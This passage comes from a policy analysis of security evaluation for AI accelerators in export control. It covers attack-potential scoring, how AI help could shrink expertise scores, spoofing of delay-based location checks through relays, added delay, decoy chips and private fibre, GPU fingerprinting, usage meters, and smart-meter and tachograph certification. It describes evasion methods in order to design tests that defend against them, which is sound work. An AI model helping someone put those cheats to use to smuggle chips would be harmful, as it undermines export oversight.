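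That is a sensible result for a regulator, but the table is less useful when each chip has a different key. O'Donoghue argues that losing one such key breaks only one device, and that the catastrophe is an attack that scales. Exploitation points measure the effort of attacking one more chip, but the method adds them to the effort of developing the attack, so two attacks can have the same total even though one scales far better.

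In one invented attack on accelerators that each have their own key, several experts spend more than four months finding a flaw in the boot code, using critical design information, over 100 chips and several bespoke machines. Anyone with standard equipment can then repeat the attack in under an hour. In a second invented attack on such accelerators, one expert within a month develops a way to extract a key, but needs a bespoke machine for one to four weeks to attack each further chip.

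| Factor | Flaw in the boot code | Key extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 + 0 | 3 + 6 |
| Expertise | 7 + 0 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 6 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Samples | 3 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 7 + 2 | 5 + 6 |
| Total | 29 + 2 = **31** | 15 + 16 = **31** |

Both attacks would support a High rating. For a smuggler with 10,000 chips, however, the flaw in the boot code is much more useful. Exploiting it on every chip would take less than 10,000 hours, about three months' work for twenty unskilled people. Extracting the key from every chip would take roughly 190 to 770 years of machine time on the bespoke machines. To finish within a year, the smuggler would need at least 190 machines at over €200,000 each. That is more than €3,800 per chip, before paying the experts. In the earlier example of two vendors, an attack cost of about $4,000 per chip was enough to make a large buyer switch.

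A regulator should therefore set a minimum for exploitation as well as for the total. Slegers gave 11 to 20 points as the typical exploitation range for an attack near the limit for smartcards in 2017. A minimum of 12, say, would pass the chip with the slow key extraction and reject the one with the flaw in its boot code. It would also tend to reject chips with other firmware flaws. GlobalPlatform's example of a flaw in the check on firmware updates gets ten points in total, only two of them for exploitation.

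Such a rule would still need a definition of the exploitation phase that fits smuggling. ENISA's script describes how to defeat one more chip, but an organisation with thousands of chips would automate the work. A machine that could open and probe ten chips at once, for example, would reduce the time per chip. For large owners, the laboratory could estimate the cost of attacking 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and publish those figures beside the points. The estimates would be rough but directly relevant to the smuggler's decision.

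The table also gives little weight to the amount of work a software attack takes. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected part of Qualcomm's phone chips that combined four vulnerabilities. Under ENISA's table, finding one such flaw scores nine points for identification if an expert needs up to a month and uses standard equipment. Finding four in a row over four months scores eleven, because the method counts expertise and equipment once for the whole attack and the extra time adds only two points. Two vendors' firmware could therefore get nearly the same score even if one took several times as much work to break.

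### What AI does to the expertise score

An attack that requires an expert scores three points more in identification and two more in exploitation than one that requires a proficient attacker. An AI model could remove some or all of that difference. By ENISA's definition, adapting a newly published attack to a particular chip takes an expert. If a model can do this and write clear instructions, a proficient person may be able to do the rest.

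Losing those five points would reduce Y's score from 35 to 30, so it would fail at AVA_VAN.5. Z would fall from 29 to 24 and no longer qualify for AVA_VAN.4. A model could also save time, and if it shortened the identification phase from over a month to under a week, each chip would lose another three points.

AI models can already do expert work on software, as the machine-checked proofs about Signal's code show. That work involved no physical attack on a chip, so it is not evidence that a model could help a beginner open an accelerator without destroying it.

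Parts of a hardware attack are closer to software work, though. An attacker may have to study firmware for weak points, write software to analyse measurements, or work out when to disturb the power supply. AI could plausibly make all of these easier. ENISA lets evaluators rate complex analysis software as bespoke equipment if nobody can buy it, but that rating would be hard to justify if a model could write the software in an afternoon.

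Manual skill is harder to replace. ENISA rates the operator of a focused ion beam as an expert even when the attack is simple and well known, because the machine takes long training to use. Most of Y's expertise points should therefore last longer than those for a firmware attack, which is another reason to worry most about logical flaws.

The scoring rules do not yet account for attackers' use of AI models. ENISA's list of equipment includes PCs, software tools and high-end graphics cards but no AI models. O'Donoghue's presentation lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find a vulnerability, without proposing a score. JHAS could treat AI as it treats mature attacks, by withdrawing expertise points for any step that a widely available model can do. It would have to review those decisions often, because the models keep improving.

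Laboratories can use the same AI models, which should help them find more flaws in their three months of testing. A regulator could require every laboratory to use models of similar ability, so that a difference between two vendors' scores was not merely the result of one laboratory having a better model. It could also ask for 36 points at certification instead of 31, which would keep a chip in the High band if the expertise needed for an attack later fell from expert to proficient. Vendors could fairly object that nobody has measured how much AI helps with attacks on hardware, and that the five-point margin is a guess.

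## Experiments on spoofing delay-based location verification

Attack-potential scores depend partly on evaluators' estimates. Testers can measure a location check's resistance to spoofing more directly by trying to fool it and recording how far the chip was from its declared site when it still passed. Researchers have published few location figures for AI chips, and none appear to come from an experiment in which someone tried to fool the check.

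### What a quick reply proves

The round-trip time *t* that a landmark measures includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If *r* is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, the signal spent at most *t* − *r* travelling there and back, and the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *r*)/2

where *v* is the speed of the signal. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows about 100 km in fibre, or 150 km at the full speed of light. If a reply takes 6 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 2 of them, the chip is within 400 km if the signal went through fibre, and within 600 km if it might have gone by radio.

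The verifier has to choose *r* and *v*, and a wrong choice can help the owner. If the owner finds a way to get the signature in 1 millisecond instead of 2, the chip can be 100 to 150 km farther away than the verifier thinks. Setting *r* to zero and *v* to the speed of light removes this risk, but makes it harder for honest chips to prove that they are close enough. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a guess, based on some experiments with real ping times, that honest chips could fail a limit using the full speed of light more than half the time.

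A slow reply proves nothing about a chip's location, because the owner can delay replies at will. A fast reply does limit how far away the chip can be, since no signal can beat the speed of light. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow could come from anywhere.

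A regulator can deal with deliberately slowed replies by setting a time limit. A reply that misses the limit fails to establish that the chip is outside a restricted country, but it doesn't establish that the chip is inside one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that slowing replies on purpose would produce a suspiciously broad range of possible locations. That is a good reason to send an inspector but not to fine anyone, because a congested network can have the same effect.

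### How an owner could cheat

| Attack | What the owner gains | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | The verifier can no longer narrow down the chip's location | A time limit on replies |
| Relay | A computer near the landmark answers for a distant chip | Timing only replies that the chip itself has signed |
| Extracted key | Any computer can sign as the chip | Protection of the key inside the silicon |
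| Decoy chip | Another chip answers in place of the smuggled one | A key or physical fingerprint unique to each chip |
| Faster reply | The chip can be farther away than the verifier calculates | A cautious choice of *r* and *v* |
| Dishonest landmark | False timings move the apparent location | Several landmarks that different people control |

A relay can work if the landmark times an ordinary ping and asks for the signature separately. Any computer can answer a ping, so one near the landmark can reply promptly while the accelerator signs in another country. A different paper also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, recommends that the host only pass on messages the accelerator has signed. If the landmark times those signed messages, a relay can only add delay. Two vendors could both truthfully advertise ping-based location checks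 even if only one vendor's check times signed messages.

Private fibre is the most practical way to get a faster reply. Data on the public internet takes detours and waits in queues, so many location methods convert delay into distance with a curve fitted to ordinary traffic. In the design that the interview-based paper recommends, about 95% of the landmarks' measurements of each other fall within the curve. An owner with a leased line can get replies faster than such a curve allows, while staying within the physical limit. IAPS puts the rent for a single strand of fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, at very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Shared among 10,000 chips, even the higher figure is less than $12 per chip a month. A fitted curve is still useful for choosing which chips to investigate, but a regulator should use the physical limit to calculate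 how far away a cheating owner's chip could be.

### Earlier work on locating computers

Researchers had worked on locating computers for websites, cloud customers and anonymity networks long before anyone applied the idea to AI chips. Many of their methods look for the point that best fits the delays to several landmarks, so an owner can move that point by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues demonstrated in 2010 that added delay could shift the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that an attacker who can also make delays look shorter can place the false location within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen target. Ordinary pings allow this because they do not protect the timing from tampering.

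Neither result breaks the distance bound, since added delay only makes the permitted region larger and a signed reply to a fresh random number cannot be sent before the number arrives. But some proposals for AI chips would use best-fit methods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, for example, describes one that uses each landmark's past measurements to find the most likely location. If a vendor quotes an accuracy of 50 km, the regulator has to ask whether this is the typical error for honest owners or the largest error a dishonest owner could cause.

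Abdou and van Oorschot's own method checks something simpler, whether a computer is inside a triangle formed by three trusted servers. They tested it on 80 computers in North America, using 34 triangles with areas equal to those of circles 100 to 400 km in radius. After they excluded computers that were inside a triangle but close to its edge, the method had 1.0% false accepts and 2.0% false rejects with 600 rounds of timing, and 2.1% and 4.1% with ten rounds. A hundred rounds did almost as well as 600, which suggests that the remaining errors came from the layout of the network and that more rounds would not remove them. The test included no attempts to cheat, so the 1.0% false accept rate measures the effect of ordinary noise.

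The same researchers suggest defending against relays by putting a small puzzle in each timed message, which the computer must solve before replying. A relay that serves many cheats must either solve all their puzzles, which creates a queue, or forward them, which adds travel time. For AI chips, the puzzle could require so much arithmetic that only an accelerator would solve it quickly, so a cheap computer with 10,000 stolen keys would be too slow. However, a longer calculation makes the reply time less predictable.

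Some researchers have also considered landmarks that give false information. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses no trusted landmarks and instead has computers in a network measure the delays between random pairs of them. On Nym, an anonymity network in which about 3,460 computers had installed the necessary software, the median error was 60 km. In a harsher simulation, the median error was 103 km, and the method identified the correct country 92% of the time. In simulated attacks, it tolerated up to 20% of the computers being dishonest, but attackers who controlled more than 30% could get false locations accepted. In 2021 work cited by IAPS, Jiang and colleagues moved a computer's apparent location by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks.

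A comparison between vendors therefore has to consider who runs the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect chip makers to set up the landmark networks. If Nvidia and AMD each ran their own, a regulator would have to compare the security of two sets of servers as well as two chips. A shared network would remove that difference, but a flaw in it would affect both vendors.

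*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) reports the farthest a computer could be from where its owner says it is, which is the most useful measure for a regulator. Suppose a landmark is 50 km from the declared site, and the timing puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark. The chip could then be up to 250 km from the declared site, on the far side of the landmark. Timing from landmarks elsewhere narrows the area where the chip could be. With 450 landmarks, the largest possible displacement was under 100 km for about 45% of honest computers and under 1,000 km for about 95%.

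The method discards some of the tightest limits in each direction in case they come from dishonest landmarks, which makes the result less precise. It also uses the kind of fitted curve that private fibre can beat, so its figures are upper limits only for an owner who relies on the ordinary internet.

### Locating a B200

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured the locations of rented servers containing either Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre GPU, or its much older V100. They timed connections to the servers from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices at published locations. For the B200, 169 devices responded. One reported an impossibly short round trip, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers excluded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed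 data centre and ruled out all 11 false sites the researchers tried. For the V100, measurements from 167 devices placed the server within 270 km and also ruled out 11 false sites.

The B200 got a tighter distance limit than the V100, but it also had a 
landmark (measuring device) closer to it, so the result does not show that the B200 is easier to locate. The closest landmark to the B200 had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km in fibre. The V100 had no honest landmark so close, and its tightest limit was 298 km. In another test, on a server in Sofia, the researchers got timings from only 30 landmarks, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. That test ruled out nine false sites, including New York and Singapore, but accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia. The number and position of the landmarks can evidently change the limit by a factor of ten or more, so comparing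 two vendors' figures is of little use unless both were measured at the same site with the same landmarks.

All these limits assume that signals travel at fibre speed. At the full speed of light, the 79 km limit rises to about 118 km, which would still be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China.

The B200 result gives less evidence about whether the method would catch an owner who cheats, because the measuring devices timed a network connection to the host server, not a reply signed by the GPU. The researchers propose to close this gap with a physical fingerprint, a map of small differences in how quickly each part of the GPU reaches its memory, which another chip should not be able to reproduce. They combine the fingerprint and the network timings in one certificate, but the GPU produces its fingerprint in a separate run, so the certificate does not prove that both results came from the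 same building. A host in the declared data centre could answer the timed connections while the GPU ran elsewhere and sent its fingerprint over the network.

The fingerprint also needs to be tested on two chips of the same model. It told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but one was an RTX 5090 and the other an RTX PRO 6000, which have different numbers of processing units. A smuggler who left a decoy behind would probably choose the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier work for the claim that chips of the same model differ too.

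### Recognising 24 H200s

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to tell apart chips of the same model. They want to replace the device key, which an owner with the right laboratory equipment might extract from the chip. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so it varies from chip to chip. A random seed changes the details of the race so that the owner cannot record one answer and replay it.

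The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's record and two as later checks, and repeated the analysis for the possible ways of dividing the runs. Matching a single check to the closest record identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of checks identified it 100% of the time (98.5% to 100%).

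These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the intervals overstate the strength of the evidence because they describe repeated runs on the same 24 chips. If some chips are inherently hard to distinguish, the relevant sample size is 24, and even a perfect score is compatible with about 12% of chips being a problem. The experiment also compared only 276 pairs of chips, while an owner of 10,000 chips could search about 50 million pairs for two that resemble each other. Tee and Happel add that nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints remain stable as a chip ages, changes temperature or moves to another country.

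A more serious difficulty for location verification is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the owner speeds up the program by 1%, perhaps by running the chip at a higher clock speed, the signal has 29 more milliseconds to travel. In fibre, each millisecond of round trip allows 100 km of distance, so the chip can be about 2,900 km farther away without the reply arriving late. At the speed of light, it can be 4,350 km farther away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a 1% speedup would be enough to hide a move between them.

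To keep the error below 100 km in fibre, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 millisecond in 2,900, or about 0.03%. Guaranteeing this seems unlikely to be possible for a program that an attacker is free to optimise. If a run took 10 milliseconds instead, a 1% speed-up would hide only 10 km, but the shorter run would also provide less information about the chip. The verifier could also time a quick signature and check the fingerprint separately, but the fingerprint would then show only that the right chip exists somewhere, and the evidence for its location would again depend on the key.

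Registering the chips would also take time. Each seed can safely be used only once, so daily checks for five years would need about 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the factory would need nearly 12 hours to register each chip. Weekly checks would reduce that to less than two hours.

### Trials on Nvidia's chips, and none on AMD's

The earlier demonstration on H100 chips is hard to assess. Avellar and Grunewald call it a rudimentary version that worked, but give no distances or error rates.

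Nvidia has since developed its own tool, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Customers install the software themselves. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that the tool will come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security and attestation features than earlier generations, and that Nvidia is looking at options for older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. If Nvidia published the figures, wide use of the tool could show how often honest customers fail a location check.

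Nobody appears to have published a trial of a delay-based check on an AMD accelerator. A regulator comparing the two vendors today would have only a prototype for the other vendor's chips, without figures.

### CSET's comparison of methods

Three CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, have done the broadest study of location methods so far. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They reviewed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based checks. Physical inspections and ping-based checks passed. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

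The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed with the number of smuggled chips each would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This is a strong result about cost, given the assumptions. But however many scenarios they ran, the researchers had to assume how well a ping-based check works, and no published experiment has measured how often one catches an owner who is trying to cheat. The comparison also does not distinguish between ping-based checks on different vendors' chips.

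Experts also disagree about some of the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. These require an owner to ship selected chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, which sounds much like the mail-in inspections that CSET found insecure. The assessments may differ partly because Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if it can be evaded. They acknowledge that an owner could send a replica or move a serial number from one chip to another.

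Physical inspections can fail too. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors switch on a sample of chips and ask for a cryptographic attestation. This would catch a dummy, but it relies on the same device key as the ping-based check. If a vendor protects that key badly, inspections of its chips also become less reliable.

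### A fair test for several vendors

A regulator could learn a lot by testing different vendors' accelerators side by side. The testers would put the chips in the same data centre, connect them through the same network equipment and time their responses from the same landmarks. They would alternate between vendors every few minutes, so that congestion affected all of them equally, and repeat the test at a second site with a worse connection. They would also test each chip idle and under full load. They could imitate distance by adding delay to the line, which is cheaper than moving the servers.

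The test could take place in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, where Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a secure area if they commit to publishing their results. The program does not guarantee GPUs, so the regulator or the vendors would have to bring them.

For each vendor, the testers would first measure how quickly the chip can reply and how much its reply time varies. The variation matters more than the average. The landmark would take the quickest of, say, 20 replies, as Sheng and colleagues typically do, to remove the effect of brief congestion. The time limit must still allow for an honest chip that is busy, and an attacker can use any time left over.

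Suppose a landmark is 50 km from the declared site and the network adds 1 millisecond to each round trip. Vendor A's chip needs at least 5.0 milliseconds to reply, and under full load the quickest of its 20 replies can take up to 5.2. Vendor B's chip can reply in 0.5 milliseconds, but under full load the quickest of 20 can take up to 2.5. To pass every honest chip, the regulator has to allow 6.2 milliseconds for A and 3.5 for B. A cheating owner can therefore spend 1.2 milliseconds on travel with A's chip and 3.0 with B's. At the speed of light, those times correspond to 180 km and 450 km from the landmark. Adding the 50 km between the landmark and the declared site gives the largest displacement that this landmark would miss:

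| What the owner can do | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chip as supplied, with a perfect private link | 230 km | 500 km |
| Also cut the chip's reply time by a fifth | 380 km | 515 km |
| Extract the key | No limit | No limit |

B's chip gives the owner more freedom to move it, even though its fastest reply is ten times as fast as A's. A's advantage shrinks if the owner can speed up the reply, because cutting the reply time by a fifth saves 1 millisecond on A's chip but only 0.1 milliseconds on B's. The testers should therefore try to make each chip reply faster than its vendor thinks possible, and calculate the displacement from the fastest time they achieve.

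Next, the testers would examine how firmly the key is tied to the chip. If the part that signs can answer from one place while the rest of the accelerator works in another, the timing shows only where the signing part is. The testers could try to separate the two and see whether the accelerator stops working. Extracting the key from the silicon takes different equipment and more time, so it belongs in the laboratory evaluation. Researchers have already extracted keys this way on some servers, so the testers would report the location result as conditional on the key being safe.

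Testing relay attacks requires a team that is free to improvise. The team would control the host server and a second computer near the landmark, connected by a fast private line, and try to make a distant chip appear local. It should use the same methods against each vendor, then spend equal time looking for weaknesses specific to each product. If vendor B's host software, rather than the chip, answers some of the timed messages, a competent team should find out within days.

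The testers would also count false alarms, since a vendor could make its displacement look small by setting a very strict time limit. If the regulator allowed B only 2.5 milliseconds, the displacement in the first row would drop from 500 to 350 km, but some busy chips that had never moved would fail. With daily checks on 10,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about ten false alarms a day. The interview-based *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. If each check wrongly failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, three in a row would happen once in a million. But failures tend to cluster because all the chips at a site share a connection, so the testers need to measure how long the failures last.

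Each vendor's result would then be one distance, such as "no undetected displacement above 400 km with at most one false alarm per 1,000 checks", together with a list of the attacks the team tried. Vendors could report it in a common format. IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft internet standard, discusses a similar claim, that one device is within a stated delay of another whose location is known. To decide whether B's result is close enough to A's, the regulator could use a non-inferiority test with a margin in kilometres.

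The acceptable distance depends on where the chips are going. A 500 km displacement would be harmless for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but worrying for one in Seoul, which is about 600 km from Qingdao in China. In Gdansk, a location check that allowed that much displacement would be useless. The regulator could add landmarks near the relevant borders instead of rejecting B's chip everywhere.

The distance also applies only while the chip replies. A location check cannot find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald note, and a chip allowed to go a month without replying could be moved anywhere in that time. Two vendors' tools with the same displacement would offer different protection if one reported missed checks within a day and the other after a month.

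## Field experience with certified meters and tachographs

A regulator can use a location check to find out where a chip is, but would need a meter to find out how hard it is working. No accelerator on sale is known to have a meter that its owner cannot falsify. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log, and that anyone who controls the host server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Accelerator meters therefore have no field record yet, but electricity meters and lorry tachographs do, and their owners can also gain by making them read low.

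### What an accelerator meter could count

The simplest meter would count the hours a chip is switched on. Multiplying those hours by the chip's top speed gives the most it could have computed. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, so 10,000 of them would need at least 116 days to reach that figure. The meter could therefore show that an owner whose 10,000 chips were on for only a month stayed below the threshold, but not that an owner whose chips were on all year passed it, because it counts idle and busy hours alike.

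| What the meter counts | What the figure would show | Why vendors' figures differ |
|---|---|---|
| Powered hours | The most the chip could have computed | Chips have different top speeds |
| Operations | How much arithmetic the chip did | Number formats differ, and some chips do more wasted arithmetic |
| Memory traffic | How much data the chip moved | A chip with more memory beside its arithmetic units moves less data for the same work |
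| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips worked on one job | Some chips forward messages for their neighbours |

Counting operations, which seems more direct, would require vendors to agree on what an operation is. Suppose vendor A's chip multiplies matrices in blocks 16 numbers wide and vendor B's in blocks 128 wide. A matrix 130 wide needs nine of A's blocks or two of B's, and each chip fills the spare room with zeros. If the meters count the zeros, A's reading is 11% too high and B's is 97% too high. Engineers usually pick sizes that avoid this waste, so the error would be smaller in practice. A regulator would also have to decide whether an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, which is much more work.

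Memory traffic varies even more with the design. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. If the chip can hold blocks *b* numbers wide next to its arithmetic units, it has to read about 2*n*³/*b* numbers from its main memory. A chip with blocks four times as wide therefore moves a quarter of the data for the same result. Metered traffic on the links between chips also depends on the design. Google joins its TPUs in a grid where chips pass on each other's messages, so several meters might count the same message, whereas Nvidia's chips mostly communicate through switches.

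### Timing a chip from outside

Monfared and colleagues try to measure a chip's use without trusting the chip, its firmware or the host. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. One puzzle is a search for a number with a rare property, which many parts of the chip can work on at once. Another is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. A third is a set of large matrix multiplications, the main work of AI models. The researchers ran the puzzles alongside language models of different sizes on two Nvidia chips, the small T4 and the H100. The table gives the average answer times in seconds.

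| Model running on the chip | Search (T4) | Squarings (T4) | Matrices (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 33.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 51.6 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2, 12 GB | – | 6.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | – | – | 4.7 |

Every model slowed every puzzle that ran alongside it, so the basic idea works. But the delay is a poor measure of how much work the chip is doing. Llama-2 used six times as much memory as TinyLlama but slowed the squaring puzzle less, probably because it used the chip's matrix units more and its ordinary cores less. A verifier would need several kinds of puzzle and new baselines for each architecture. The experiment did not include AMD's or Google's chips.

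The search puzzle's answer time also varies widely because it depends on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation equals its mean. A verifier would need around 70 puzzles, or 20 to 40 minutes, to tell an average of 19.0 seconds from one of 33.3 with about a 1% chance of error either way. The squarings are far steadier, varying by about 0.02 seconds on an idle T4.

A fourth test checks the memory. The verifier places 60 GB of random data in an H100 with 96 GB of memory, then asks at random times for a calculation on it. If the owner has moved the data to the host server to make room, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. This delay exposed the 48 GB model, which did not fit in memory alongside the data. A 9 GB model does fit, so the test would miss it. The test also deprives honest owners of 60 GB of memory on an expensive chip.

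The researchers set no thresholds, give no error rates and do not claim that their method resists every attacker. The most serious gap for a regulator is that the method can recognise a model of GPU but not an individual one. The researchers accept that an identical GPU might answer in place of the one under test. If the verifier sent each chip a five-second puzzle every two minutes, one idle H100 could answer for about 24 busy ones. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to keep only about 400 idle, and could easily spare them. Tying each answer to a device key would help only if the vendor protects the key well.

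### How to test meters from several vendors

A regulator could calibrate the meters by running the same job on each vendor's chips. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take eight H100s about ten hours at 40% of their top speed. If vendor B's meter records 1.5 × 10²⁰, the regulator can divide that meter's readings by 1.25.

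That factor will hold only for similar jobs, so the testers should repeat the exercise with other model designs and number formats. If B's factor ranges from 1.1 to 1.5, the regulator should use 1.1 to work out the most computing an owner might have done. Otherwise an owner could choose jobs that read low.

Next, a team free to improvise would try to make each meter undercount. It might cut the power just before the meter saves its total, load older firmware, or move work to parts of the chip that the meter doesn't count. If those parts provide 5% of the arithmetic on A's chip and 30% on B's, an owner could hide far more on B's chip without breaking any cryptography. Each vendor's result would be the largest share of the computing that the team hid, equivalent to the undetected displacement in a location test.

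### Germany's wait for three vendors

A smart meter gateway is a box that collects readings from a building's electricity meters and sends them to the companies that need them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote a single profile for all vendors, the *Protection Profile for the Gateway of a Smart Metering System* (2014), which requires AVA_VAN.5. The profile dates from spring 2014, and the first gateway, from Power Plus Communications (PPC), passed in December 2018, more than four and a half years later. Sagemcom's followed in September 2019, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, and EMH metering's at the end of that year. Vendors spent part of that time designing products, so evaluation accounts for only part of the delay. But if an accelerator profile took as long to produce its first certified chip, several generations of chips would come out in the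 meantime.

The third certificate mattered because a 2016 law made installation compulsory only once three independent companies offered suitable gateways and BSI had confirmed this. BSI did so in January 2020. Its *Allgemeinverfügung zur Feststellung der technischen Möglichkeit zum Einbau intelligenter Messsysteme* (2020) cites Common Criteria certificates as evidence of security but relies on manufacturers' declarations for interoperability.

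About 50 metering companies challenged the decision. In March 2021 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster suspended it in emergency proceedings as probably unlawful. The court said the devices had no interoperability certificates and could not have obtained them (quoted in Wohnungswirtschaft heute, 2021). Becker Büttner Held, the law firm that brought the case, says BSI may update technical rules but may not go below the minimum functions set by the statute. The dispute was about what the gateways could do, so the ruling is not evidence that any of them was insecure.

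The government took the view that the ruling directly affected only the claimant, and it refused to lower the requirements (Deutscher Bundestag, *Verzögerungen beim Roll-out intelligenter Messsysteme*, 2021). Three vendors then had their gateways recertified with functions that the court had criticised as missing, according to the energy industry association BDEW (2022). BSI eventually withdrew its decision but let installation continue (stadt+werk, *BSI kippt Markterklärung*).

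Parliament abolished the three-vendor rule in May 2023. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Neustart der Digitalisierung der Energiewende* (2023) justified the change on the grounds that the most innovative manufacturer should set the pace, without waiting for two others to catch up. The bill also planned 29 more posts at BSI, compared with ten in the American estimate for the Chip Security Act. The BSI posts would cost about €2.8 million a year, for work that includes writing profiles and technical rules faster.

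The three-vendor rule is a poor model for chips. It ensured that no vendor had the compulsory market to itself, but it also let slower companies hold up a faster one. If exports had to wait for three certified accelerators, Nvidia's rivals might benefit from failing certification. Counting certificates also did not establish that the gateways were equally good, since all three lacked functions that the law required.

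### Whether the gateways proved equally secure

Judged by their certificates, smart meter gateways come closer to equivalent assurance than any AI accelerators do. The gateways from PPC (BSI, 2021), Theben (sec-certs) and EFR are all certified against the same protection profile at AVA_VAN.5. Two laboratories evaluated the gateways from PPC, Sagemcom and EFR, and a single certification body, BSI, supervised both. BSI monitors each evaluation to keep ratings uniform and finishes with a comparability check, according to its report on EFR's gateway (BSI, 2026). A regulator for AI chips could copy both practices.

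No attack within the High band succeeded against EFR's gateway under the conditions its certificate assumes. One condition is that the building gives the gateway, the meters and the connection to the gateway's security module basic physical protection, and that only authorised people can reach them. But the gateway is normally on the customer's premises. The meters and the security module, which stores the keys and has its own certificate, are outside the target of evaluation. BSI's *Protection Profile for a Smart Meter Gateway (SMGW-PP)* (2024), the newer version of the profile, requires "passive detection of physical attack", which means the gateway must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. EFR uses a sealed plastic case for this.

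This is reasonable for electricity. An attack through the network might reach many gateways, and PPC's *Jahresrückblick 2025* (2025) reports 1.2 million in its network management alone. A household that tampers with its meter changes only its own bill. If it uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year at a hypothetical 30 cents each, hiding a tenth saves it €105 a year. The household would also have no reason to attack the gateway, because the gateway would protect and deliver a doctored meter's false readings as usual.

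The certificates therefore show that BSI examined several vendors' gateways in the same way, but not whether the gateways have been equally resistant in use. Judging that would require knowing how many of each vendor's gateways inspectors had opened and how many of those had been tampered with. Even if inspectors had found no tampering, that would be weak evidence about accelerators, because few customers have much reason to tamper with a gateway.

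### Tachographs and the magnet

A digital tachograph records when a lorry driver drives and rests, so that officers can enforce the legal limits. Hauliers have a stronger motive to falsify the record, because doing so gets them more hours out of each driver. Thales, which sells tachograph technology, says over six million trucks and buses have the system. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals along a cable to a recording unit in the cab, and each driver has a smartcard.

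A tachograph vendor needs three certificates. The security certificate comes from a Common Criteria evaluation, which includes AVA_VAN.5 for current recording units and motion sensors. The functional certificate confirms that the device records what the law requires. The interoperability certificate comes from a laboratory at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, which checks that each product works with other vendors' cards and units. The EU therefore tests interoperability independently, whereas German gateway makers simply declared it.

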